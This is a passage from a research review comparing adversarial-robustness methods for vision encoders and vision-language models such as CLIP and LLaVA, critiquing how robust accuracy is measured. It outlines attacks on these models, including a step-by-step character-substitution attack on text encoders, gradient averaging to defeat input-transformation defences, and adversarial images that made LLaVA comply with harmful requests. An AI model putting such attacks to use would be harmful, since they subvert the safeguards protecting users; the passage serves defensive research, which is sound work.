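The five groups of figures come, in order, from Schlarmann, Khodabandeh, Waseda, Xing and Zhang, each with colleagues. Figures are comparable within a group but not between groups. For example, AdvFLYP's 37.7 percent doesn't mean it is more robust than LORE, because the attack on AdvFLYP had a quarter of the budget used against LORE. The models in SAFT's group also had a smaller training set than those in the other groups.

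Results for one method can differ widely even with the same encoder and budget. Khodabandeh et al. and Xing et al. both trained FARE on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 at 1/255, then attacked it on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Khodabandeh et al. measured 61.0 percent robust accuracy, while Xing et al. measured 20.0 percent. The choice of attack can't explain the gap, because ordinary ten-step PGD had already reduced Xing et al.'s encoder to 21.4 percent. Xing et al. trained with only two PGD steps, which may have been too weak for FARE. AdvFLYP's large lead over FARE may therefore be partly because FARE was poorly trained.

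Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. One example is TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to focus on the parts of an image that match the label's text. Xing and colleagues measured its average robust accuracy at 37.9 percent under PGD but 0.07 percent under AutoAttack, as one would expect if its gradients had become uninformative. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9 percent under AutoAttack with different training images, and no one has explained why the two AutoAttack results differ.

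The disagreement affects SAFT, which builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR was 3.9 points under PGD but 1.2 under AutoAttack. Some of the measurements also look inconsistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, TGA-ZSR scored higher under AutoAttack (49.0 percent) than under PGD (47.9 percent), although AutoAttack should be the stronger test.

### What an average can hide

Several of these averages include PCAM, a dataset of medical images in two classes. Waseda and colleagues report that a large FARE encoder got 48.0 percent of them right both with and without an attack. The encoder probably gives nearly every image the same label, so attacks don't change its accuracy, but its labels are useless.

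Including PCAM in the average can even reverse a ranking. On ViT-L/14, FARE's average robust accuracy is 25.5 percent with PCAM, compared with 24.7 percent for FARE with captions. Without PCAM, the version with captions is ahead, at 24.3 percent to 23.5 percent. In the first group of the table, leaving out PCAM shrinks FARE's lead over TeCoA from half a point to almost nothing, and FARE's main advantage there is on clean images.

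The loss of clean accuracy also varies widely between datasets. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 96.0 percent on STL-10, which contains everyday objects, but from 62.6 to 18.3 percent on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. When LLaVA used this encoder, its score on a test of whether it can tell if an object is in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3. Anyone planning to use a robust encoder should therefore test it first on their own kind of images.

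On ImageNet itself, TeCoA's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 44.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for FARE. Labels seem to help when the final task uses the same classes as training.

### Robust text encoders

A robust image encoder doesn't help against an attacker who can alter the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) addresses this with LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to text. LEAF trains the text encoder to give a sentence with a changed character nearly the same features as the original encoder gave the unchanged sentence.

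PGD can't search over letters directly, so LEAF uses a different attack:

1. Choose 50 random positions in the sentence and try a space at each.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the features most.
3. Try 50 random characters there and keep the most damaging one.

The attack took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of an existing attack, and produced nearly as robust an encoder. It is not allowed to create new English words, because changing "cat" to "car" changes the meaning. Without this rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent.

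Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested ViT-L/14's text encoder on sorting news articles by topic while an attacker changed one character. Robust accuracy was 44.5 percent with a robust image encoder alone and 63.2 percent after LEAF training. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 2 points, both on clean images (74.7 to 72.6 percent) and under image attacks at 2/255 (47.6 to 46.0 percent). For the text tests, they used the slower existing attack, which is a fairer check than reusing LEAF's own, but they didn't test attacks that change the image and the text together.

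### Large-scale training without the old features

FARE ties the new encoder to the original encoder's features, which an attacker can easily move. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying compatible with the original encoder limits robustness. They instead used AdvXL, a family of large encoders trained on a web-scale set of attacked images and their texts, and then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with these encoders.

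To choose encoders before this expensive step, they trained a single matrix for each robust encoder to convert its features into CLIP's, then tested the converted features in zero-shot classification under attack. AdvXL did well, but encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. The result supports training on large collections of images and texts, although the AdvXL models also differ in size.

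Under strong attacks, the AdvXL encoders scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and 11.7 points higher on question-answering accuracy than encoders like FARE's. Adversarially training the complete vision-language model added another 1.9 and 4.3 points, respectively. These gains require retraining everything after the encoder, which FARE avoids, and the far more compute-intensive adversarial pretraining.

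Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, and performance fell on both clean and attacked images. Singh and colleagues had found a similar result on a smaller scale, where restricting the head of an ordinary network recovered little robustness. A language model is a much more powerful head, but apparently it can't make good use of features that an attacker controls either.

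### Leaving the pretrained encoder untouched

Some defences change the image before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder does not need retraining. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each image. This raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with robust models, and barely reduced its performance on clean images.

In these tests, however, the attacker knew the model's weights and gradients but not that the user would transform the image. Athalye and Carlini's attack on the denoiser shows that such results can be weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who knew about the transformations could average the gradient over many random versions of them, much as Tramèr and colleagues averaged over noise to defeat a detector. Until someone runs such an attack, the result is evidence only that the defence works against attackers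 who don't know about it.

The certified method of Xia and colleagues also keeps the encoder's weights fixed. No adapted attack can break its guarantee, but the guarantee covers only perturbations with a very small L2 norm.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a system that adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders and trains a third on the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD relies on the more confident heads. The method changes the pretrained encoders, but it needs only one round of adversarial fine-tuning for many tasks.

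Averaged over 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised clean accuracy on traffic signs from 79.2 to 94.5 percent. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (93.3 to 93.6 percent) and STL-10 (82.6 to 82.5 percent). The gain on traffic signs may come mainly from the third encoder, which was trained directly on traffic signs. ZePAD also assumes an attacker who builds perturbations on the public encoder. An attacker who knew the whole system could attack all three encoders and the confidence rule together, which would be a much harder test.

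Fine-tuned encoders like FARE's are easier to evaluate because they add no transformation or detector that an attacker might overlook. An attack run through the new weights is therefore already adapted to the defence, but the TGA-ZSR results show that it still has to be strong.

### Larger budgets and other norms

Robustness falls quickly when attacks exceed the perturbation budget used in training. The FARE version of base-sized DINOv2 that Khodabandeh and colleagues trained at 4/255 fell from 44.0 percent accuracy at that budget to 6.5 percent at 8/255. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, fell from 37.7 percent at that budget to 20.4 percent at 2/255 and 4.0 percent at 4/255. Training with a larger budget helps, but usually lowers clean accuracy further.

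Attacks with a different goal can be less effective even at very large budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, it complied with 12 requests without an attack and 36 under an attack with a budget of 64/255. With FARE's encoder, it complied with 13 and 23. They warn that these preliminary results may overestimate robustness, because better attacks of this kind may follow.

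All the comparisons in the table use the L-infinity norm for both training and testing. They don't measure how the encoders would do against an attacker with an L2 budget, who could change a few pixels far more than any attack in training did.

Ordinary image damage, such as blur or compression, is another kind of change outside the training budget. On a standard set of damaged ImageNet pictures, Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE trained at 2/255 did considerably worse than the original CLIP. LORE's performance dropped much less, and it beat the original on heavily JPEG-compressed pictures.
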